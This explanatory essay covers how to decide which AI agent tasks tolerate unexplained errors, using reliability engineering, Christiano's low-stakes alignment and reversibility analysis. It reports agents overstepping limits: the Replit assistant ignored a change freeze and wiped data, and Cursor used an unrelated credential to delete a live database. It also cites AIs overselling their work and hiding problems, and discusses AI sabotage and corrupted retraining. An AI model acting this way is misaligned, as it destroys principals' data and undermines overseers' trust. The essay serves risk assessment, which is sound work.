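# Deciding which AI agent tasks can tolerate unexplained errors and which require understood failures

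## Two grounds for relying on an AI agent: a low error rate and an understood error

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. Most current agents have a language model at their core. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans, calls a tool, observes the result, updates its state and acts again. Anyone who deploys an agent has to decide which tasks to hand over, and can do so on two grounds. One is that the agent fails so rarely that its errors are tolerable, whatever their cause. The other is that engineers know what makes the agent fail and have removed the cause or blocked its effects.

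Suppose a company gives one agent two jobs, summarising internal meetings and making changes to the live customer database. The agent does 200 of each a month, and in testing it got 1% of each wrong. For the summaries, the error rate is nearly all the company needs to know. About two a month will be wrong, somebody who sat in the meeting will probably notice, and the correction takes minutes. Knowing why those two went wrong would hardly change what the company does.

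The database also gets about two wrong changes a month. A wrong change could be a misspelled street name or a deleted table, and either would count as one error in the 1%. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, April 2026) reported that the coding agent Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites another case, in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An agent that did this after 9,999 correct changes would have an error rate of only 0.01%. The company needs to know whether the agent can delete the database, what would cause it to, and what would prevent it.

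### Errors, failures and failure modes

Reliability engineers distinguish errors from failures. *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, defines an error as a gap between the actual value and the correct one, and a failure as the loss of the ability to perform a required function. For example, a shutdown valve may be required to close within 15 seconds. If its designers aimed for 10, a closing time of 12 seconds is an error, but the valve has failed only if it takes more than 15. Similarly, a misspelled name in a meeting summary is an error, while a summary that reports the opposite of what the meeting decided is a failure.

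The distinction depends on a written requirement, which agent tasks often lack. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They also count unacceptable processes as failures. An agent that corrects a customer record with a password it had no permission to use has failed, even if the record is now right.

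Lundteigen and Rausand's slides define a failure mode as the way a failure looks from outside. A pump, for example, can deliver nothing, too little, too much, or an unsteady flow. An agent's failure mode is better defined as a distinct way of going wrong, with its own trigger and mechanism, because failures that look the same can need different remedies. An agent might delete the wrong table because of an ambiguous name, a stale note in its memory, or an instruction that an attacker planted, and each of these causes needs a different remedy.

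An unexplained error is a wrong output or action whose cause nobody knows. Aggregate reliability is how often a system succeeds over many uses, whatever causes the failures; for the company's agent, it is 99%. An understood failure is one whose trigger and cause engineers know well enough to predict when it will recur and to verify a fix. A plausible explanation that makes no predictions doesn't qualify.

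### Random and systematic failures

Safety engineers have long used a related distinction. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, divides all failures of safety equipment into random hardware failures and systematic failures (clauses reproduced in Ladkin, 2018, *Systematic and random error in systems*). A random hardware failure results from physical degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation will eliminate it. Any failure that is not a random hardware failure counts as systematic, including those that begin with a mistake in the specification. These definitions come from the 2010 edition, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the next edition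 as expected in early 2027.

A rate describes random hardware failures well. Nobody can say which of a thousand valves will stick this year, but the number that stick is fairly steady, so an operator can plan for it. According to the standard's notes, the rate of systematic failures can't be predicted accurately, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. Repairing the equipment without modifying it will usually leave the cause of a systematic failure in place. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023) describes how engineers concentrated on random failures when safety functions were implemented in hardware, and shifted their attention to systematic failures once software took over.

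Why, then, do software errors seem to strike at random? Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the explanation. Software does not wear out. Its faults are there on the first day and stay until somebody removes them. But the program receives a stream of inputs that nobody fully controls, and a fault shows only when the stream happens to contain an input that triggers it. The errors look random because the inputs arrive unpredictably. If every input has the same probability $p$ of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ inputs is

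$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At $p$ = 1%, a hundred database changes carry a 63% chance of at least one failure.

The calculation holds only while $p$ stays constant, and $p$ belongs to the program and its inputs together. Suppose the agent's whole 1% comes from tables whose names appear in both the test database and the live one, that it always fails on those, and that one request in a hundred involves such a table. Then the company buys a competitor, merges the records, and a third of all requests now involve a shared name. The error rate jumps to 33% although nobody has touched the agent. An engineer who knew the trigger would have seen this coming. An engineer who knew only the rate would have had no warning. (Measuring a very small $p$ by testing is a further difficulty, and a severe one.)

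### What a language model's sampling adds

A language model also introduces chance from inside the system. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one with a pseudo-random number generator. In an agent, a different token can lead to a different action. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that receives the same message in three runs. It asks a clarifying question in one, checks the account first in another, and recommends escalation to a human in the third.

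An agent's results can still vary when operators set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the likeliest token and should in theory remove chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which draws on 60,000 agent runs, found that success rates at temperature zero still varied from one run of a test to the next, sometimes more than at higher temperatures. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI lab Thinking Machines, identified a cause. The lab sent a model one question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

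The variation came from the load on the server. The number of requests the server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, which affects the rounding and occasionally changes which token ranks highest. When the lab fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers came out the same, though generating them took longer. This is a good example of an understood fault because its trigger and mechanism are known and its fix has been verified. The fix doesn't make the answers more correct, so an agent could still delete the wrong table every time.

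The failure classes in IEC 61508 don't fit such a system well. Under the standard, a failure caused by an unlucky token is systematic because no hardware broke. Yet according to an ISO technical report quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, systematic failures occur with probability 1 once their conditions are met, and a sampled failure need not. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) offers a more useful description, in which each task has its own probability of success for a given agent. That probability is built in, as a bug is, but the outcome of any one run is a random draw. When the trigger for such a failure recurs, the failure occurs at a steady rate rather than every time.

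Their framework also shows why one test score cannot settle which sort of failure an agent has. Take two agents that both succeed 99% of the time. Agent A has a 99% chance on every task. Agent B always succeeds on 99 tasks out of a hundred and always fails on the other one. If $\rho$ is a task's probability of success, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]+\mathrm{Var}(\rho)$$

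The left-hand part is noise between runs of the same task, and the right-hand part is difference between tasks. Agent A's 0.0099 is all noise, while Agent B's is all difference between tasks. Because the totals match, a test that runs each task once cannot tell the agents apart. Running each task ten times would, because B would fail the same task every time. If somebody can spot a bad result before it does damage, a second attempt by A will nearly always succeed. Second attempts don't help B, but a rule that keeps it from being given the one task it fails removes every error.

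Real agents show both patterns at once. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one configuration five times over 32 test points. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time and sixteen varied. The overall quality score barely changed between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100. Some of the fifteen may also be unreliable, since a point with a true success rate of 90% passes all five runs 59% of the time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in another. The model Doubao scored 0.10 in all three of its runs, which *SaaS-Bench* takes as a sign of a deterministic failure mode. Three runs make it reasonable to guess that the failure has a consistent trigger, but they don't identify the trigger.

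### How often, how badly, and why

People who discuss an agent's reliability tend to conflate how often it fails, how badly, and whether anyone can say why. A good answer to one of these questions does little to answer the others.

Rabanser and colleagues separately measure how often an agent violates a constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations, and how severe the violations are, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. This product can hide the difference between frequent minor violations and rare serious ones. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with high-severity violations in 1%. The weights are also too close together, since losing a customer database is much more than four times as bad as a minor policy breach.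 Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would obscure rare catastrophes, but averaging severity within the safety score can obscure them too.

Whether anyone knows an error's cause is separate from how often it occurs and how much harm it does. NASA likewise rates a failure's severity separately from certainty about its cause. The Feynman answers varied often but harmlessly, and for a known reason, whereas a deletion can be rare, ruinous and unexplained. An agent can sometimes be useful even when nobody knows why it errs. Rabanser and colleagues consider an agent that completes nine tasks in ten but fails unpredictably. They remark that people may find it helpful as an assistant and still be right to refuse to let it work alone. The agent errs as often and as unpredictably in both roles, but an assistant's user reviews each output before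 it takes effect, so an error does less harm.

Explaining one output is also different from knowing how a system fails. Mallett reported that Cursor produced an apology after wiping the database, and people can mistake text like that for a diagnosis. Pan and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent the process that produced its conclusion. Even a correct explanation covers only its own case. If engineers establish that a shared table name led to one deletion, they still do not know how many other ways a deletion can happen. To know a system's failure modes, they need a list of them, with a trigger, cause, warning sign and control for each, and some reason to believe that the list includes the important ones.

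IEC 61508 notes that engineers can induce a systematic failure by simulating its cause, and the team can use this to check any single entry. They can put the shared name into a copy of the database and run the agent again. If the agent deletes the wrong table about as often as they predicted, they have probably found the trigger. If it never does, their explanation remains unsupported.

### Four tests for choosing between the two grounds

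This kind of understanding takes a lot of work, and with machine learning it is often unavailable. ISO/IEC concede that it is difficult to explain why machine learning functions behave as they do. Requiring such an explanation for meeting summaries would be a waste. Four tests help to decide when a low error rate is enough.

The test of loss and reversibility covers the worst thing the agent could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how much time, money and effort that would take. In what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour counts. The test of measurability is whether a feasible amount of testing could establish the error rate that the task requires. The test of correlation is whether errors occur together more often than chance predicts, so that one cause could spoil a thousand cases or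 make the agent and its checker fail at the same time. The test of adversarial pressure is whether something, such as an attacker or training against a grader, selects for the cases in which the agent or its checker fails.

This ordering is an original synthesis of alignment theory, safety engineering and agent governance, not an established standard. Loss comes first because a company can often judge it before running any tests, by checking the agent's permissions and its own backups.

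## When average performance is enough: the low-stakes condition

*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines a low-stakes setting as one where only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. The company's meeting summaries fit this definition, but changes to its live database don't as long as a single change can delete the entire database.

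Christiano wanted to split the problem of aligning an AI system, which means getting it to do what its developers intend, into two parts. Developers need a good objective to train the system on, and they need the system to keep to that objective in situations that training never covered. When the stakes are low, they can largely ignore the second part because they can keep training the system on whatever situations turn up. For the same reason, they can leave many errors unexplained.

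### The formal condition

Say that an AI receives inputs $x[1],\dots,x[T]$ and produces outputs $y[1],\dots,y[T]$. Write $U[t](y)$ for the expected utility if the AI outputs $y$ at step $t$ and an aligned model makes every decision after that. The stakes, $\rho$, are the most that the choice of a single output can change $U[t]$. The latency, $k$, is the delay before retraining takes effect: developers can train on everything up to step $t$ in time for the decision at step $t+k$. The low-stakes goal is a total utility within

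$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$$

of an aligned model's, where $O$ means "up to a constant factor".

The product $\rho k$ is roughly the damage the AI can do before retraining corrects it. Because the total shortfall grows with the square root of $T$, quadrupling the number of decisions only doubles the total and halves the average shortfall per decision.

$U[t]$ covers the whole future, so $\rho$ includes every later consequence of a decision. Deleting the database deprives the company of everything it would have done with the data. If an AI could disable its own retraining, that one decision would prevent all the corrections that developers would otherwise have made.

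### Why the bound should hold

An agent's total shortfall compared with an aligned model is the sum of the losses from each of its decisions. Suppose a company would end up with 100 units of value if an aligned model made three database changes. An agent makes them instead and gets the first one wrong, which lowers the final value by 2 units even if everything afterwards goes right. It gets the second right and the third wrong, which lowers the value by 1 more. The company ends up with 97 units, a shortfall of 3.

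This works in general because an aligned model that takes over at step $t+1$ starts from whatever the agent left behind at step $t$. If $y^*$ is the aligned model's output, then $U[t+1](y^*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t])$. The intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

$$U[1](y^*[1])-U[T](y[T])=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U[t](y^*[t])-U[t](y[t])\big)$$

Learning theorists call the left-hand side regret. The right-hand side is a sum of losses on single decisions, and training can reduce those.

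In online training, a system makes a decision, receives feedback and adjusts. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which nudges the model's parameters in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. If the loss is convex (shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys to get stuck in), a standard result limits the regret to

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of each nudge, $D$ is the greatest distance between two settings of the parameters, and $G$ is the steepest slope of the loss. The left-hand term is the loss from adapting slowly, and the right-hand term is the loss from overreacting to single cases. Their total is smallest, at $DG\sqrt{T}$, when $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$. The bound depends on $\rho$ because the slope is steeper when a wrong decision does more harm. Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Universal Online Convex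 Optimization With Delayed Feedback* that no method has a better guaranteed rate than $\sqrt{T}$ for convex losses in general.

This result doesn't require future inputs to resemble past ones. When the inputs change, the system does badly until retraining on the new cases restores its performance. For example, after the merger, a third of the 200 changes the agent makes each month involve a table with a shared name, and it fails on all of them. If the company retrains it monthly and one round is enough, the merger causes about 67 wrong changes, or 11 hours of corrections at ten minutes each. The feedback only has to mark those changes as wrong, so nobody has to discover that shared names were the trigger. But if one of those 67 changes deletes the database, retraining at the end of the month is too late to prevent it.

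The proof assumes a convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not convex. Christiano acknowledges this and offers a heuristic argument instead. Where SGD fails to find the best parameters, the failure should affect aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model SGD could have learned. Any satisfactory alignment method also needs an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. The experiments Christiano knew of in 2021 broadly agreed with the theory. A smaller gap remains because the standard theorem compares the learner with the best fixed parameters, while Christiano's aligned model can change over time. Christiano expected similar methods to close this gap.

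That seems reasonable for a research programme. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to compare it with the clerk it would replace, because an agent can match the best learnable model and still do worse than the clerk.

### The bound in numbers

Suppose each decision is worth $v$ when made well, so that $T$ decisions are worth $vT$. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound as a share of the total value is

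$$\frac{\rho k}{v\sqrt{T}}$$

| Most that one decision can cost ($\rho$) | Delay in decisions ($k$) | Bound after a million decisions | Decisions needed to bring the bound to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 10 | 1% | 1 million |
| $v$ | 1,000 | 100% | 10 billion |
| $100v$ | 10 | 100% | 10 billion |
| $10{,}000v$ | 10 | 10,000% | 100 trillion |

At 100%, the guarantee is meaningless, because an agent that destroyed all the value would still satisfy it. If a single decision can lose 100 times the value a good one adds, that weakens the bound as much as a hundredfold increase in delay would. This is true however rarely the agent makes such a decision, because $\rho$ is a maximum.

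Christiano's formula is too pessimistic about delay, at least for convex losses. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, describe a simple remedy for feedback that always arrives $k$ decisions late: run $k+1$ copies of the learner and let them take turns. By the time a copy's turn comes round again, it has the feedback on its previous decision. Each copy therefore learns as if there were no delay, over $T/(k+1)$ decisions, and their regrets add up to

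$$(k+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{k+1}}=\sqrt{(k+1)T}$$

A delay of 1,000 then gives a bound of about 3% after a million decisions, instead of 100%. Qiu and colleagues obtain nearly the same rate with a single algorithm and delays that vary. Joulani and colleagues show that if the inputs come from a stable source, delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it, which lowers the bound further. None of these results helps with $\rho$. With a delay of 10 and one decision that can lose $100v$, the improved bound is still 33%.

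The company's agent makes 2,400 database changes a year, so it would need more than 400 years to reach a million decisions. After one year, with $\rho = v$ and $k = 10$, Christiano's bound is 20% of the total value. The agent may well do much better, since the bound holds even for the worst possible sequence of inputs. Errors in the meeting summaries are plainly tolerable, and we don't need a theorem to see that. The formula is more useful as a guide to what to check, which is how much harm one decision can do and how long a mistake can keep repeating.

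### What the argument takes for granted

The training objective must reflect the real utility of each output, including consequences that appear much later. Christiano concedes that nobody can compute this exactly. He would accept an AI that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people know. The AI must also be unable to corrupt its training or seize resources before retraining can change its behaviour.

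Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have worked out what a slightly wrong objective would cost. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, propose training an AI through debates in which a second AI looks for flaws in its answers. They allow that even a well-trained system would make mistakes in some fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases, and the bound becomes

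$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\varepsilon' T)$$

The added term grows as fast as the total value. With $\rho = v$, $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon'$ at 1%, the value lost to learning falls to 0.1% of the total after 100 million decisions, but the value lost to the imperfect objective stays at 1% however long the system runs. More training on the same objective doesn't remove this loss.

Their proposal also shows how developers might make a consequential job low-stakes. The AI does research in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a paper. Then the developers reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error the AI makes, and ask how many bad actions it would need to sabotage the research. Suppose a run involves 1,000 actions, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and sabotage takes at least 30 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the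 chance of 30 or more in one run is below one in a million. If one bad action is enough, a run will almost certainly contain one. The argument also depends on the runs being isolated, so that the AI cannot spread the sabotage over several of them. Buhl and colleagues consider the argument "not strong with current techniques", partly because nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model isn't holding back during training.

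### When one error is too many

Christiano had already described the opposite case in *Learning with catastrophes* (2019, first published in 2016). He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people will not accept it even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He judges a learning algorithm by the probability that it ever causes a catastrophe in use, and by the reward it earns if it doesn't.

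An excellent average is no protection here. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too costly. Standard theory adds up payoffs, so a bad one matters less and less as the total grows. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is a product instead. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of getting safely through decision $t$, given that nothing has gone wrong before, the chance of getting through them all is

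$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

An agent that is 99.9% safe at each decision has practically no chance of making a million decisions without a catastrophe. If the risk is one in a million per decision, the chance of at least one catastrophe over those million decisions is 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a risk of about one in 100 million per decision. For harm that is irreversible but comes in degrees, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds up the damage across decisions and requires the total in excess of what a supervisor would cause to approach zero. Ordinary theory requires only the average excess to approach zero.

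To train an agent to avoid something that must never happen, Christiano assumes that developers can consult an oracle, such as a quality analyst, who judges whether a record of the agent's observations and actions is catastrophic. The records can be invented, so training doesn't require a real catastrophe. In principle, the developers could run the agent in every possible environment, add each catastrophic record to its training data with a penalty, and repeat until they find no more. This process would end if the agent were a competent learner, but there are far too many possible environments to test. Christiano therefore suggests training a second AI to construct situations in which the agent fails. If this adversary loses enough rounds in a row, the developers hope that the agent won't cause a catastrophe in the real world either. Christiano didn't think the method could work on its own.

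The set-up also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. In a comment on *Learning with catastrophes*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah called this a fairly strong assumption. If the environment can do anything, it can cause a disaster however the agent acts. The oracle would then have to judge whether the agent's actions would foreseeably cause harm. That aim is narrower than preventing every catastrophe, but probably more sensible.

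An agent can also ask a human mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. They also prove that the agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and an action that was safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. The agent can then ask only about unfamiliar situations, and both its extra risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking fall towards zero.

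The bound on the extra risk shrinks very slowly, however, roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, where $T$ is the number of decisions and $n$ is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. With ten numbers and a million decisions, the bound is about 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithms. By then the agent might have asked for help about 720,000 times. These are upper limits, and a real agent could do better, but they are too loose to justify approving a deployment.

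None of these methods requires anyone to explain a failure. Adversarial training, for example, can remove a dangerous behaviour that nobody understands. But high-stakes tasks require a justified claim about situations the agent has not yet met, and a good record in past situations supports such a claim only weakly. Understanding a failure can strengthen the claim. An engineer who knows that shared names lead to deletions can check every shared name in the database, including those the agent has never touched. Engineers can also make the catastrophe impossible, for instance by removing the agent's permission to delete tables.

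### Harm in a thousand small pieces

In the original essay, Christiano raised an objection to the low-stakes setting. In a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, no single decision would matter much. But AI could still do enormous harm if people couldn't understand what it was doing, because the situation would deteriorate one small step at a time.

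The same could happen with the company's summaries. Suppose the agent tends to leave out objections. No single summary is wrong enough for anyone to correct it, and the measured error rate stays at 1%. After three years, the managers believe their staff agreed to several things that the staff opposed.

This is consistent with the bound. If the objective included the full harm of each omission, the agent would learn to stop making them. The harm builds up because the objective leaves it out, so it belongs in the term that grows with $T$. But this doesn't help the company, which would have called its summaries low-stakes and watched the error rate as advised. A small loss per decision is harmless in the long run only if somebody can detect it. Buhl and colleagues face the same problem with research papers that are misleading without being false. They reset the datacentre to limit coordination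 between runs, and they concede that errors that are harmful only in combination may need other methods.

### Does the condition hold in practice?

In his 2021 summary of Christiano's essay, Shah wrote that he did not expect the low-stakes assumption to be true in practice. It was meant to isolate an easier problem whose solution might help with the hard one. Shah still liked the assumption because it is about the environment rather than the AI. This also makes it useful to a company, which can change an agent's permissions and can inspect them far more easily than its motives. One commenter worried that researchers who assume low stakes might end up favouring training methods that raise them. Christiano replied that the assumption does not help a method that itself creates high stakes.

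Opinions differ on how much of the low-stakes problem remains. One later commenter on the essay considered it solved because existing techniques are good enough when no small set of decisions can be disastrous. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher quoted in Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, makes a similar case for AI development as a whole. He thinks alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. He expects no new model to suddenly gain a decisive advantage, since models are expensive and progress has been smooth. This amounts to claiming that $\rho$ is small for the whole world, which is much harder to check than one company's permissions and backups. In the same article, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, described current work as alignment "on easy mode" because models were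 not yet really superhuman.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disputes even the modest version. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he reports that AI systems often oversell their work and fail to mention problems, mainly on large tasks that are hard to check. He attributes this mainly to how developers grade such tasks in training, which would make it a fault in the training objective. His evidence comes mostly from his own use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually difficult work. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current systems "pretty aligned" objected to its mood but not to its particular claims. Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on work like his, but he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree about the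 result.

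## Step one: estimate the worst loss and whether it can be undone

The low-stakes condition concerns single decisions, so a company has to check it for each action an agent can take, not once for the whole job. Suppose the company from the earlier examples adds customer service to its agent's work, which includes reading customers' records, drafting and sending replies, paying refunds and deleting duplicate entries. Labeling the whole job low-risk would let the agent delete records unsupervised, while labeling it high-risk would require somebody to approve every lookup.

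The first step is therefore to list the actions and write down four things about each: the most that one error could cost, who would bear the cost, how long the error could go unnoticed, and what undoing it would take. The company's list might begin like this:

| Action | Most that one error can cost | Who bears it | How long it can go unnoticed | What undoing takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's record | Almost nothing while the data stays inside the company | Customer | Indefinitely | Nothing to undo |
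| Draft a reply for a clerk | A few minutes' work | Clerk | Minutes | Discarding the draft |
| Send a reply | A false promise, or another customer's data | Company and customers | Until somebody complains | A correction, after the customer has read it |
| Pay a refund | $50, the cap | Company | Until the next check of the accounts | Asking for the money back |
| Delete a duplicate entry | The whole database | Company and all its customers | Minutes | A separate, tested backup |

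The maximum loss depends on what the agent is able to do, whatever its instructions. The agent in the last row is only supposed to remove duplicates, but its password lets it delete any table, so the maximum loss is larger than the task suggests. The Replit assistant had been told to freeze all changes, according to Fortune (2025). That instruction did not lower the maximum loss, and the assistant ignored it and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

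A cautious rule is to rate each tool by the worst thing it can do. *L3M* (2026) describes software for running agents that follows this rule. It lets a tool be declared harder to undo than its listed effects suggest, but never easier. Under this rule, a command line gets the worst rating because it can do almost anything. A company can give a better rating to a narrower form of the same action if it is sure the form really is narrow. Even a database query that begins with "SELECT", the usual command for reading data, can call a function that changes something.

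The nine-second deletion that Mallett reported shows how easily an action can be missing from the list. The data belonged to PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. In April 2026, Cursor was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

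Crane had created that credential to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could delete anything else. To foresee the loss, Crane would have had to check what every credential the agent could find on the machine allowed, because a list of the agent's intended actions would not have shown the risk. The rental firms bore much of the loss. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the firms had no record of who they were.

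### Exposure before correction

For an action that an agent repeats, the company can estimate how much could go wrong before anyone stops it:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{actions per hour} \times \text{hours until detection and halt} \times \text{maximum loss per action}$$

The first two factors together give the number of decisions the agent makes before anyone corrects it, which was $k$ in Christiano's bound.

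Say the agent pays 40 refunds an hour, of up to $50 each, and a clerk checks them at the end of a ten-hour day. The exposure is 40 × 10 × $50, or $20,000. But if the agent also works at night and nobody checks the refunds between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, the delay is 63 hours and the exposure is $126,000. The company should record the weekend figure, because it is estimating the worst case.

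This is the maximum, and the usual loss will be far lower. If the agent gets 1% of its refunds wrong, it will make about four wrong refunds each weekday, which cost at most $200 in total. To lose the full $20,000, it would have to get all 400 wrong by the maximum amount. That is very unlikely to happen by chance, but a single misreading of the refund policy could cause it.

The formula's estimate should not exceed the total that could be lost. A company can lose its only database just once, so the first action does all the damage, however quickly somebody reacts. For other actions, the loss grows until the error is corrected. A wrong price in an online shop costs the company more with every sale, so the company should estimate the loss at the end of the delay.

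People can also underestimate how many actions an agent takes per hour if they think of how fast a clerk works. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted files at that speed. That is about 466 files a second, so a user who stopped the agent after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,600.

### What undoing takes

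Agent software often includes an undo function, but it may not reverse everything the agent did. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's state from the state of the world. An operator can always restore the agent's state by cutting its working record back to an earlier point. Whether the operator can also restore the world depends on what the agent did.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set out three requirements for undoing an action exactly. Somebody must have a full record of the state before the action. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it.

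A backup can restore the company's data, but it can't undo what the agent has done outside the company's systems. If the agent emails a customer the wrong delivery date, the company can send a correction, but the customer may have already taken the day off work. If the agent accepts a supplier's offer, the contract stays in force even if the company deletes the order from its database, and the company may have to pay to get out of it. Leaked data is even harder to undo, because the company can't know who has copied it.

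Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. An R0 action changes nothing. Restoring a saved copy exactly reverses an R1 action. A further action can make up for an R2 error at a known and limited cost. Recovering from an R3 action requires a human, an outside process or an open-ended amount of work. An R4 action is irreversible.

They applied these classes to 536 tools that agents can use and rated 333 of them R0. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 in R4. These are draft ratings, and the classes are hard to apply consistently. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. Much of the difference came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A company should therefore answer those questions for its own case instead of copying ratings from a list.

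Restoring even a good backup can erase work people have done since it was made. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a person then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the person's work every time. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit kept the person's work. When both edits fell on the same line, that method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Similarly, if the company's agent corrupts some addresses on Monday and somebody notices on Thursday, restoring Monday's database would delete three days of orders.

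The engineer Alexey Grigorev discovered another weakness of backups in February 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which he wrote as alexeyondata, describes how Claude Code deleted the DataTalks.Club course platform, including two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file listing everything it manages. He had moved to a new computer without that file, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create duplicates. He asked the agent to remove them.

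While it did so, Grigorev copied the old file across, and the agent replaced the new file with it without his noticing. The agent then proposed letting Terraform delete whatever Terraform had created. Grigorev thought this logical and didn't intervene. But the old file listed the real platform, so Terraform deleted the platform and its automatic backups.

Amazon, which hosted the platform, had a copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and its staff restored the database 24 hours after the deletion. He had spent part of that time planning for permanent loss. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and every night a program restores one of them to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. He also no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

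PocketOS had a similar escape. Its recent backups were on the same volume as the database, and the newest one Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest, but it eventually recovered the data. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps off-site copies of all its customers' data in case of disaster, and the recovery presumably relied on these. The customers got their bookings back, though too late for that Saturday.

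How easily a deletion could be undone depended on how it was requested. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a request sent directly by software, as Cursor's was, took effect immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had deleted the wrong volume with such a request and asked for help in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab has since announced that the 48-hour delay applies to both methods.

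In both incidents the data survived because the hosting company had a copy that the agent could not reach and the owner did not know about. By contrast, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a loss of months of work. A company filling in its list should count a backup only if the agent's credentials can't delete it and somebody has successfully restored from it, and should write down how long the restoration took.

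### Why reversibility doesn't settle the matter

Letting the agent do anything reversible and nothing irreversible would get many cases wrong, although the rule would be simple to enforce.

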